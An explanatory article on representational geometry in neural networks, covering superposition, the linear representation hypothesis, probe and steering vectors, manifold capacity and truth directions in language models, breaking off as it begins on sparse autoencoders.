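# Disentangling representational geometry in neural networks

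## Activations, features and three meanings of "disentangled"

Representational geometry is the study of how neural networks arrange their internal states in space. Each layer turns an input into a list of $d$ numbers, which can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. Some properties of the input may correspond to a direction in that space, others to a flat region or a curve. Disentangling a representation roughly means finding out which shape goes with which property and separating the properties from one another. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem to build generative models with one control per property, and neuroscientists took it up to make sense of recordings from many neurons at once. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what trained networks compute, now work on it mostly in large language models. These groups use "disentangle" or "untangle" to mean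 different things.

### From a token to an activation

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer holds two kinds of component: attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on, so that, in the notation of the online notes *Mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025), slightly shortened,

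$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \sum_k c_k^{(l)}\big(x^{(l-1)}\big),$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the vector after layer $l$ and $c_k^{(l)}$ is the output of component $k$. (In many models the MLP works on the sum that already includes its own layer's attention heads, which the formula glosses over.) The running total is the residual stream, a picture that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

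An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one token or input, and activation space is the space that contains all of that layer's activations. In language models, this space usually has thousands of dimensions. Researchers can copy activations out of a running model and change them. Changing an activation during a run to see what happens to the output is called an intervention. An intervention that aims to push behaviour in a chosen way, such as making the text more cheerful, is called steering.

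### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

If a layer computes only two numbers, each activation can be drawn as a point on a plane, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. An arrow's direction is the way it points, whatever its length. The dot product of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so for $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$ it is $3\cdot1 + 1\cdot2 = 5$. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, here $5/(\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{5}) \approx 0.71$, which means an angle of 45 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

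A subspace is a flat piece of the space that runs through the origin, such as a line on the graph paper or a plane in three dimensions. A manifold is a smooth shape that may bend. A circle drawn on the paper does not fit inside any line, but it is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, the angle, fixes a position on it.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the sentiment of a text. The term is less settled than it sounds. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered counting any function of the input as a feature, then only properties that humans understand, and finally chose properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this last definition is slightly circular. A representation is linear, in their sense, if the activation is a weighted sum

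$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its representation vector, the vector that the network adds when the feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do represent features as directions in this way, though it comes in several versions.

Reading a feature out of an activation can require a different vector from the one used to write it in. Let $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (1,1)$, so that the activation is $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_2)$. The activation's dot product with $w_1$ is $x_1 + x_2$, which mixes the two features, but its dot product with $(1,-1)$ is exactly $x_1$. This makes $(1,-1)$ a probe vector for feature 1, meaning a vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value. When all representation vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, each one is its own probe vector,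 which makes the distinction easy to forget.

### Why single neurons make poor units

There is little theoretical reason to expect the individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful units of representation, though they are the obvious candidates. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would give the same model with different coordinates. The stream is therefore said to have no privileged basis. In real transformers, however, single coordinates do stand out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from this finding and tentatively attributes it to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

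The coordinates inside an MLP are special because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these coordinates. Some neurons correspond closely to a feature. For example, some early neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. Neurons that match a feature this closely seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated kinds of input. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, draws the usual conclusion that if many neurons jointly carry each piece of information, researchers should study the vector space of the whole layer.

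Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways. In the first, the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes. For example, a network might store two features in two neurons along the diagonals $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the diagonals are orthogonal, so a probe along each recovers its feature perfectly. The more serious case is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

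Three features in two dimensions show how this can work. Place their representation vectors 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

$$w_1 = (1,0),\quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two of the vectors is $-\tfrac12$. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the activation is $w_1$, and its dot products with the three vectors are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The two negative readings are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, which makes the readout exact. If features 1 and 2 both have value 1 and feature 3 is absent, the readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so after the ReLU both features come out at half their true value. If all three have value 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero. The scheme is useful only when features are sparse, meaning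 that each is usually absent and few occur together.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such layouts in training. Their toy model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to rebuild it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the representation vectors and $b$ is a learned offset. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions. They also worked out what share of a dimension each feature gets:

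$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

with $\hat w_i$ the arrow $w_i$ scaled to length 1. For the three-spoked wheel this is $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise to real networks, but were much less sure that the tidy polygons would. Real networks also have far more room, because a space of thousands of dimensions can hold vastly more nearly perpendicular arrows than it has dimensions.

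### Three uses of one word

In representation learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to obtain useful codes for data, a "disentangled" code represents the factors of variation separately. For pictures of objects, these factors might be colour, size and orientation. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) uses the common definition, in which a change in one dimension of the code corresponds to a change in exactly one factor. This definition depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating a disentangled code by 45 degrees is enough to violate it. It also doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors and, according to the same paper, suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

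Looser definitions exist, and *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that no definition has won wide agreement. In *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a component of the code may cover a group of factors, provided that varying the component changes the decoded output exactly as varying those factors would. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) drops the coordinates and requires only that two variables lie along perpendicular directions, so that the representation of one does not change with the other. All these definitions raise the question of identifiability, which is whether the data and assumptions determine a unique decomposition, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Unlabelled data alone are not enough to determine one.

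Neuroscientists usually say "untangling", and they mean something different by it. One object produces many different patterns of activity as its position, size and lighting change. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* traces the idea of untangling these patterns to DiCarlo and Cox in 2007. In an example from *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), the responses to all dog pictures form one object manifold, and the responses to all cat pictures form another. ("Manifold" is used more loosely here than in geometry and can include a scattered cloud of points.) The representation is untangled if the classes are linearly separable, meaning that a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line, can have all the dogs on one side and all the cats on the other. Size and position do not need their own axes.

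In language model interpretability, disentangling mostly means undoing superposition by recovering all the features and their representation vectors from activations that have fewer dimensions than features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this differs from the goal in representation learning, where work on factors of variation often assumes that a few important variables explain the data. Superposition, by contrast, is the natural way to store a great many rare features, each unimportant by itself. The same researchers suspect that superposition is a major reason why separating factors has been difficult.

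Four pictures are enough to show how the meanings differ: a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. Suppose a network puts colour on the horizontal axis and shape on the vertical one, each as +1 or −1, so that the pictures sit at the corners of a square. Each axis carries one factor, and two features in two dimensions need no superposition. But if the task is to tell the red circle and the blue square from the other two, the code fails the test of untangling, because these pictures sit at opposite corners and no straight line separates them from the rest.

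If each picture instead has its own coordinate in a four-dimensional space, every way of sorting the pictures into two groups becomes linearly separable, using the vector with +1 for one group and −1 for the other. But colour no longer has an axis, since turning red into blue changes one pair of coordinates for circles and another pair for squares. A colour probe trained only on circles would normally end up as $(1,-1,0,0)$, which gives zero for both squares, while a probe trained the same way on the two-dimensional code works on squares without further training. Ostojic and Fusi describe this trade-off for neural activity in general: random, high-dimensional patterns permit many different splits but generalise badly.

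### Measuring untangling

Whether one particular hyperplane exists is a yes-or-no matter. Manifold capacity turns it into a quantity. Take $P$ object manifolds in a layer of $N$ neurons, give each manifold a random label, plus or minus, and ask whether a hyperplane separates the two groups. When $P$ and $N$ are large, the chance of success drops sharply from near 1 to near 0 as the ratio $P/N$ passes a critical value $\alpha_c$. That value is the capacity, in effect the number of classes per neuron that a linear readout can handle. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, give its limits: at most 2, when every manifold has shrunk to a single point, and $2/M$ when each manifold is $M$ points with no common structure. In between, a good approximation for manifolds of many dimensions is

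$$\alpha_c \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D},$$

where $R$ is the manifold's radius relative to the distance between manifold centres and $D$ is the number of directions in which it spreads. Both are weighted towards the points that determine where the separating boundary can go. Small, low-dimensional manifolds are easy to separate.

Cohen and colleagues measured these quantities in AlexNet, an early image classifier. From the first layers to the last, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. With these values, the approximation gives a capacity that rises from under 0.02 to about 0.13. The changes were very small in a network with the same architecture and random weights, so training accounts for most of them.

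A representation with high capacity can still be worse in other ways. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compared ten versions of ResNet-50, three trained with labels and seven without. Training with labels gave higher capacity because it shrank the object manifolds more. Training without labels left larger manifolds that pointed in more similar directions, and closer alignment went with lower error in reading out variables such as an object's position and rotation. So the networks that were better at untangling did worse on alignment, which is related to the separation of factors but differs from it, since aligned manifolds need not give each factor its own axis. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) adds that high-dimensional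 manifolds lower capacity but help a simple classifier learn a new category from a few examples.

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) applied the measure to a language model in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 nested true-or-false expressions, each with 31 operations. The model got 99% of the final answers right when it wrote out its steps, and 59% when it had to answer at once. They took the activations at fixed points in the written steps, sorted them by whether one chosen sub-expression was true or false, and computed the capacity for those two classes. This capacity is $2/N^*$, where $N^*$ is roughly the number of random dimensions needed to separate the classes.

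Capacity rose just before the model wrote down the value of the sub-expression, fell back close to the random baseline, and rose again, less steeply, when a later step needed that value. Linear probes trained on the same activations stayed above 90% accuracy while the model worked through the next two sub-expressions. Probe accuracy can stay high while capacity falls because a probe may use every dimension of the layer to find one separating hyperplane, whereas capacity depends on how few random dimensions are enough for that separation. Chun and colleagues use "retention" for separability in the full layer and "readiness" for separability in a few random dimensions. They argue that the model keeps old results stored while it clears space for the current step.

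"Readiness" is a somewhat stronger term than the evidence supports. The second rise persisted when the prompt made the model hide the intermediate values in its text, which counts against the idea that the model was only preparing to print them. But the prompt changed the text, not the geometry, so it remains open whether the computation needs the high capacity. The same pulse appeared in a second task, with prose descriptions of loan-style applicants, and in three other models, two tested on the true-or-false expressions and one on the prose task. But both tasks have a fixed tree of steps, and all four models are modest in size.

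Measuring capacity requires someone to have already chosen the classes, so it does not show which properties a network represents or what a representation is made of. Researchers hold four views on what a representation is made of. The prevailing view in interpretability is that features are directions in activation space, typically with many more features than dimensions. Others hold that many features are curved shapes, with the values of a concept such as the day of the week laid out along a manifold. Researchers with a stricter view count a variable as a feature only if the network's computation uses it, and they rely on interventions to find such variables. Sceptics hold that a clean decomposition may not exist, and that any list of features partly reflects the method that produced it.

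## The view that features are directions

The idea that features are directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The vector from "king" to "queen" is therefore roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", so one direction seems to represent gender for many words.

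The evidence was less consistent than this famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one kind of analogy test but below 30% on a larger benchmark. The idea still spread, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues turned it into a general claim about neural networks. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" that year and 447 in 2025.

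The general claim is that activations break down into features that can be understood independently of one another, and that each feature has its own direction. The activation has to be a linear function of the feature values, but the features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. Whether a sentence is sarcastic, for example, is not a weighted sum of its words, and a network may need many layers to compute it.

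Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the better the match, so the obvious way to compute a feature produces a linear code. The next layer starts by taking dot products, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. And whatever a network learns to do with a direction carries over to every input where that direction appears, which reduces the training data it needs. They concede that a network could encode information non-linearly and decode it over several layers, but they expect this to be inefficient. These arguments explain why linear codes would be useful, but they don't establish how often real networks use other codes.

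### Strong, weak and other versions

"Networks represent features as directions" could mean all features or only some. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates the two readings. In the weak version, some or many of a network's features are directions, while in the strong version all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because researchers can find many linear features without knowing what share of all features they make up. The difference matters for one proposal for making AI systems safe, which is to list all of a model's features and check each for danger. This makes little sense if a good part of the model's computation doesn't correspond to directions that could be listed.

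Smith also points out that much work further assumes that each direction has one meaning that a person could understand in isolation. This assumption could be false even if the strong version is true. A network might store a loop counter along a clean direction, but nobody would recognise it from the texts that activate it, because a counter only makes sense as part of the procedure that uses it.

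Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) distinguish three versions of the hypothesis, according to what a direction can be used for. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". In Lee and colleagues' summary, the subspace version holds that the differences within all such pairs lie in one shared subspace. The measurement version holds that a linear probe can read the concept's value. The intervention version holds that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept.

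At a model's last layer, a little algebra connects word pairs to measurement. The model scores each candidate token $y$ by the dot product of the activation $h$ with an output vector $u_y$, and it turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is therefore

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h\cdot u_{\text{queen}} - h\cdot u_{\text{king}} = h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

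Subtracting the output vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gives a probe vector for how strongly the model prefers "queen" to "king". This holds by construction in any model with this kind of output step. Whether the same difference vector works for "actor" and "actress" is an empirical question. Park and colleagues show that all three versions agree under a particular choice of inner product, which they call the causal inner product. However, the approach needs pairs, and many features, such as whether a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, have no natural opposite.

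### Reading and writing take different vectors

Measurement and intervention generally need different vectors, even for the same feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this distinction the basis of their theory. The earlier example of a probe vector used representation vectors of unequal length, but the difference doesn't depend on that. Let the representation vectors be

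$$w_1 = (1,\ 0),\qquad w_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

Both have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. The matching probe vectors are

$$p_1 = (1,\ -0.75),\qquad p_2 = (0,\ 1.25).$$

Each probe vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other one. If feature 1 has value 1 and feature 2 has value 0.5, the activation is

$$h = 1\cdot(1,\ 0) + 0.5\cdot(0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.3,\ 0.4).$$

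The first probe returns $1.3 - 0.75\cdot 0.4 = 1$ and the second returns $1.25\cdot 0.4 = 0.5$, which are the true values of the two features. Reading feature 1 with its own representation vector instead gives 1.3, because feature 2 adds 0.3. Reading feature 2 the same way gives 1.1, more than twice its true value.

The vector for writing feature 1 is $w_1$. Adding it to the activation raises feature 1 by 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged. Steering with the probe vector, scaled so that feature 1 still rises by 1, also lowers feature 2 by 0.6, because the scaled vector is $(0.64,\ -0.48) = w_1 - 0.6\,w_2$.

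The two kinds of vector can differ much more than this. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all representation vectors share one large component and all probe vectors share another, nearly perpendicular to the first. If the shared components are three times as long as the individual parts, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, while a feature's probe vector and representation vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. Given enough dimensions, the readout still works, because each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. A high cosine between two representation vectors therefore doesn't show that the network mixes the features up. Such arrangements can't occur if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the readout error is small, because each feature's two vectors then nearly coincide.

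### Two ways to find a direction from labels

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is the classic supervised study of a feature direction, in this case truth. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", each labelled true or false. To find where in the model to look, they took a prompt that ended with a false statement placing Chicago in Canada and asked for a verdict. Then, for one token position and layer at a time, they replaced the activation with the one from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. If the verdict moved towards "true", that activation mattered. Activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, were among those that mattered, although the city's name appears much earlier. This suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement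 there.

With activations from those positions, the simplest method is difference in means. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

Any property that is equally common in both groups cancels out.

The other method is to train a linear probe, usually by logistic regression. For each statement, the probe computes $\sigma(v\cdot h + b)$, where $v$ is a vector, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is treated as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts $v$ and $b$ step by step to make the correct labels more probable. This favors a vector that separates true statements from false ones, which may differ from the vector that the model itself adds for true statements.

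In the two-feature example, let feature 1 be truth and feature 2 be something unrelated that varies from statement to statement. The difference in means, $\theta$, is then $w_1$, the representation vector. Logistic regression can separate the groups better by cancelling the variation in feature 2, so it tilts towards $p_1$, the probe vector. Marks and Tegmark treat this tilt as a defect if the aim is to find the truth direction, but it is useful if the aim is only to read the label. They also give a formula for getting from one vector to the other, which multiplies $\theta$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix within the groups. This shrinks the components of $\theta$ along directions in which the activations vary for reasons other than truth. In the example, with a little random noise in every direction, it turns $(1, 0)$ into a vector close to the line of $(1, -0.75)$.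 Statisticians have known the corrected method since the 1930s as linear discriminant analysis.

If difference in means recovers the vector that the model writes with, it should work better for interventions. To test this, Marks and Tegmark computed vectors from one set of statements and applied them to another, claims about what Spanish words mean. They added the vectors to activations for false claims and subtracted them from activations for true ones. A score of 0 means that the model's classifications didn't change. A score of 1 means that the model classified false statements as true with the same confidence as it did true ones, or the reverse.

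| Source of the vector | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| City statements | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

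In the 13-billion-parameter model, difference in means did much better than logistic regression, even though both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, its advantage was much smaller, and logistic regression did slightly better at turning true into false.

As a control, Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference-in-means vector from text that made no factual claims and differed only in whether the last token was a likely continuation. As a truth probe, this vector did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable text. Yet in the intervention test on the smaller model it scored 0.70 and 0.54. They could not fully explain this, but note that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. A good intervention score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents truth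 in particular.

### What happened to the truth direction

Negation was the harder test, and Levinstein and Herrmann had already pointed out that earlier truth probes failed on sentences with "not". Marks and Tegmark saw that in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for plain statements about cities was opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in layers after that.

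They suggest that a second feature is involved, something like "these two things are closely associated". Call the representation vector for truth $t$ and the one for association $a$. Among plain statements, the true ones are also the ones that pair associated things, like Paris and France, so the difference in means points along $t + a$. Among negated statements it is the false ones that pair them ("Paris is not in France"), so the difference points along $t - a$. If $t$ and $a$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the two differences is

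$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

This is close to −1 when association dominates, 0 when the two are equally strong and close to 1 when truth dominates. The values across the layers are what one would expect if the truth component grew relative to the association component. Training on statements together with their negations helps because the association terms cancel: $(t + a) + (t - a) = 2t$.

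Later work has mostly supported this. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that truth lies in a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction that points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The subspace stayed two-dimensional for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German, and similar subspaces appeared in Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe was nearly perfect on the simplest plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the probe almost always ranked false statements above true ones in layers 4 to 10, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers.

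Other probes have generalised less well. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, fell close to chance on some other datasets. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements are so uncontroversial that "true" can't be told apart from "commonly believed". Training on labels finds a direction that separates the labelled examples, but it may not be the direction for the intended feature if the two groups also differ in other ways.

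### How many features can a layer hold?

Garg and colleagues ask how far superposition can go if linear probes must still be able to read every feature. Suppose there are $m$ features, with values between −1 and 1, and at most $k$ of them are active (not zero) at once. Choose a representation vector and a probe vector for each. The requirement is that every probe reads its feature with an error below $\varepsilon$, whichever $k$ features are active. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to

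$$k^2\log m$$

is enough, where the constant depends on $\varepsilon$. They also prove that no choice of vectors can do with much less, because the requirement forces the number of dimensions to be at least proportional to $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$. If non-linear readout is allowed, older results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, bring the cost down to about $k\log(m/k)$.

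With either linear or non-linear readout, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is compatible with linear readout. But when $k$ features are active at once, the number of dimensions required grows roughly as $k^2$ for linear readout and as $k$ for non-linear readout.

The reason is interference. When probe $i$ reads an activation, it returns

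$$p_i\cdot h = z_i\,(p_i\cdot w_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(p_i\cdot w_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$. The sum is the interference. If each dot product in it can be as large as $\mu$, then $k$ active features can together contribute up to $k\mu$, so $\mu$ has to be below $\varepsilon/k$. Random vectors with $d$ coordinates have typical dot products of about $1/\sqrt d$, and keeping every pair among $m$ vectors below $\mu$ takes about $(\log m)/\mu^2$ dimensions. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives $k^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$.

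To show that cleverer vectors can't do much better, Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of all dot products $p_i\cdot w_j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most $d$. A theorem by Alon implies that if the rank of such a matrix is too low, some entry off the diagonal must be large. They apply this to every subset of about $m/4k$ features and find an interfering pair in each one. By Turán's theorem, a result from graph theory, there are then so many of these pairs that at least one probe receives interference above $\varepsilon/k$ from $2k$ different features. At least $k$ of these features shift the reading in the same direction, so the error exceeds $\varepsilon$ when those $k$ are active together.

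A non-linear decoder avoids the problem by decoding all the features jointly. The standard method chooses the list of feature values with the smallest total size among those that would produce the observed activation. A linear probe applies the same vector whatever else is active, so it has to work even when the other active features interfere the most. Adding a threshold and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change the lower bound when features are either on or off. So the ReLU in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues can filter out only a limited amount of interference.

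Elhage and colleagues argued that storing features linearly makes them accessible to the next layer. Garg and colleagues found that linear accessibility is an additional requirement, and a more demanding one than linear storage.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether worst cases occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, chooses the representation vectors at random and requires only that the readout succeed with high probability for one fixed set of $k$ active features. Positive and negative interference then mostly cancel, so the total grows with $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$, and about $k\log m$ dimensions are enough. For a million features, ten of them active, and an error below 0.5, the random construction in Garg and colleagues' proof needs about 22,000 dimensions to cover every possible combination. Vompa's formula,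 without noise, gives about 1,500 for a 99% chance of success on one combination. Most language models have layers with fewer than 22,000 dimensions but well over 1,500.

Both calculations use random directions, but a trained network's directions are not random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions, so that each helps the readout of the other. The same arrangement could cause errors with "Christmas in July". Networks may also store features in ways that linear probes can't read. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes "linear superposition", where a linear decoder can recover the features, from "non-linear superposition", where it can't. If a model relied heavily on non-linear superposition, the hypothesis would hold for how its features are written but not for how they can be read.

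### The Othello result

Sometimes a probe fails because the researcher has chosen the wrong feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied a small GPT-style model trained on records of the board game Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached accuracies of only 62 to 75%. When the probes were instead trained to distinguish "my" discs from "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth layer. The poor results for black and white therefore did not show that the model stores the board non-linearly.

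Both results can be true of the same activations. Suppose one number is +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and a second number is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. If the network stores the numbers along separate directions, their four combinations form the corners of a square, with the black discs at two opposite corners. As with the red circle and the blue square earlier, no straight line separates these two corners from the other two.

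The result supported the linear view, since a better description of the feature revealed a nearly perfect linear code. It also exposed a weakness in the view. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and that even their examples of non-linear codes can be seen as linear codes for "more exotic features". If researchers can keep redefining the features until a probe works, no experiment can refute the view.

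### Can the hypothesis be tested?

Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, which they state as the claim that "some" features are linear, lets a defender dismiss any feature that isn't a direction as never having been one of the "some". New models cause a similar problem, because evidence from one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

The Othello discs are enough to establish that some features are linear. But researchers also cite the hypothesis to justify using linear tools on other features in other models, and Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers that do this. They also cite evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which refutes the stronger claim that all features are single directions. The circle is much weaker evidence against Smith's wording, "all (or the vast majority)", and testing that claim would require some way to count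 features.

Their remedy is to make smaller claims. A statement that a feature is linear should name the model, the layer, the feature and the distribution of inputs, and it should also say which of two things it asserts. The first is formation, meaning that the feature is linearly readable at that layer. Formally, there must be a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\ y(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

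where $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value, $\ell$ measures the error, $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error one will accept. The second is use, meaning that changing the feature in the activation changes the model's output accordingly. A probe can only establish formation. Establishing use takes an intervention.

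The truth experiments show why a claim of linearity needs to specify the statements it covers. In an early layer, truth can be linearly readable over both plain and negated statements, but with vectors that point in opposite directions. "Truth is linear in layer 6" would be correct for each distribution separately, but it would mislead anyone who expected a single direction to cover both. Testing on a mixture of the two reveals that no single direction does.

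The definition is too easy to satisfy when $\mathcal D$ is a small, fixed list of examples. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, some hyperplane will normally separate 354 points under any labelling, including a random one, so the formation claim would be true even for meaningless features. Researchers avoid this by testing probes on examples that weren't used for training, and a good statement of the claim should require such a test.

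The drawback of the narrower definition is that it replaces one claim about neural networks with a very large number of claims about particular cases, and gives us no reason to expect the next one to hold. A theory of when features become linear would provide that reason. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whom Lee and colleagues single out for attempting such a theory, studied relations between pairs of things in the models GPT-J and OLMo. They found a linear map from the subject's activation to the object's when the pair often appeared together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The link between frequency and linearity is a testable prediction, though so far it rests on a correlation.

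### Theory at the last layer, evidence in the middle

The best theoretical support for linear features covers the last layer but not earlier ones. Park and colleagues' results depend on the output step, in which the model takes dot products with token vectors. Jiang and colleagues (2024) show that the softmax and the usual training objective favour linear structure in that layer.

Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues collect examples of this. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. The readout of times and places stops improving about halfway through. In a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Experiments have also found non-linear representations most often in the last layer.

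Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem. The two bodies of work may partly concern different kinds of features. The last-layer theory deals with concepts that distinguish one possible next word from another, like "king" and "queen". The middle-layer experiments mostly deal with properties of the text so far, such as its sentiment or truth, and a model may no longer need these in the same form once it has determined the next word. The argument that later layers can easily use linear features applies to the middle of the network, but it is informal and can't be used to predict which layers should show the effect most strongly.

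## Sparse autoencoders: separating directions without labels

Probes and differences in means can only find features that someone has thought to label. If a language model stores millions of features in superposition, nobody can write a labelled dataset for each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for.

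Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) descend from sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to learn a dictionary of small wave-like patches from natural images. Researchers began applying SAEs widely to language models in 2023 and soon found directions in small transformers for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of numbers $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

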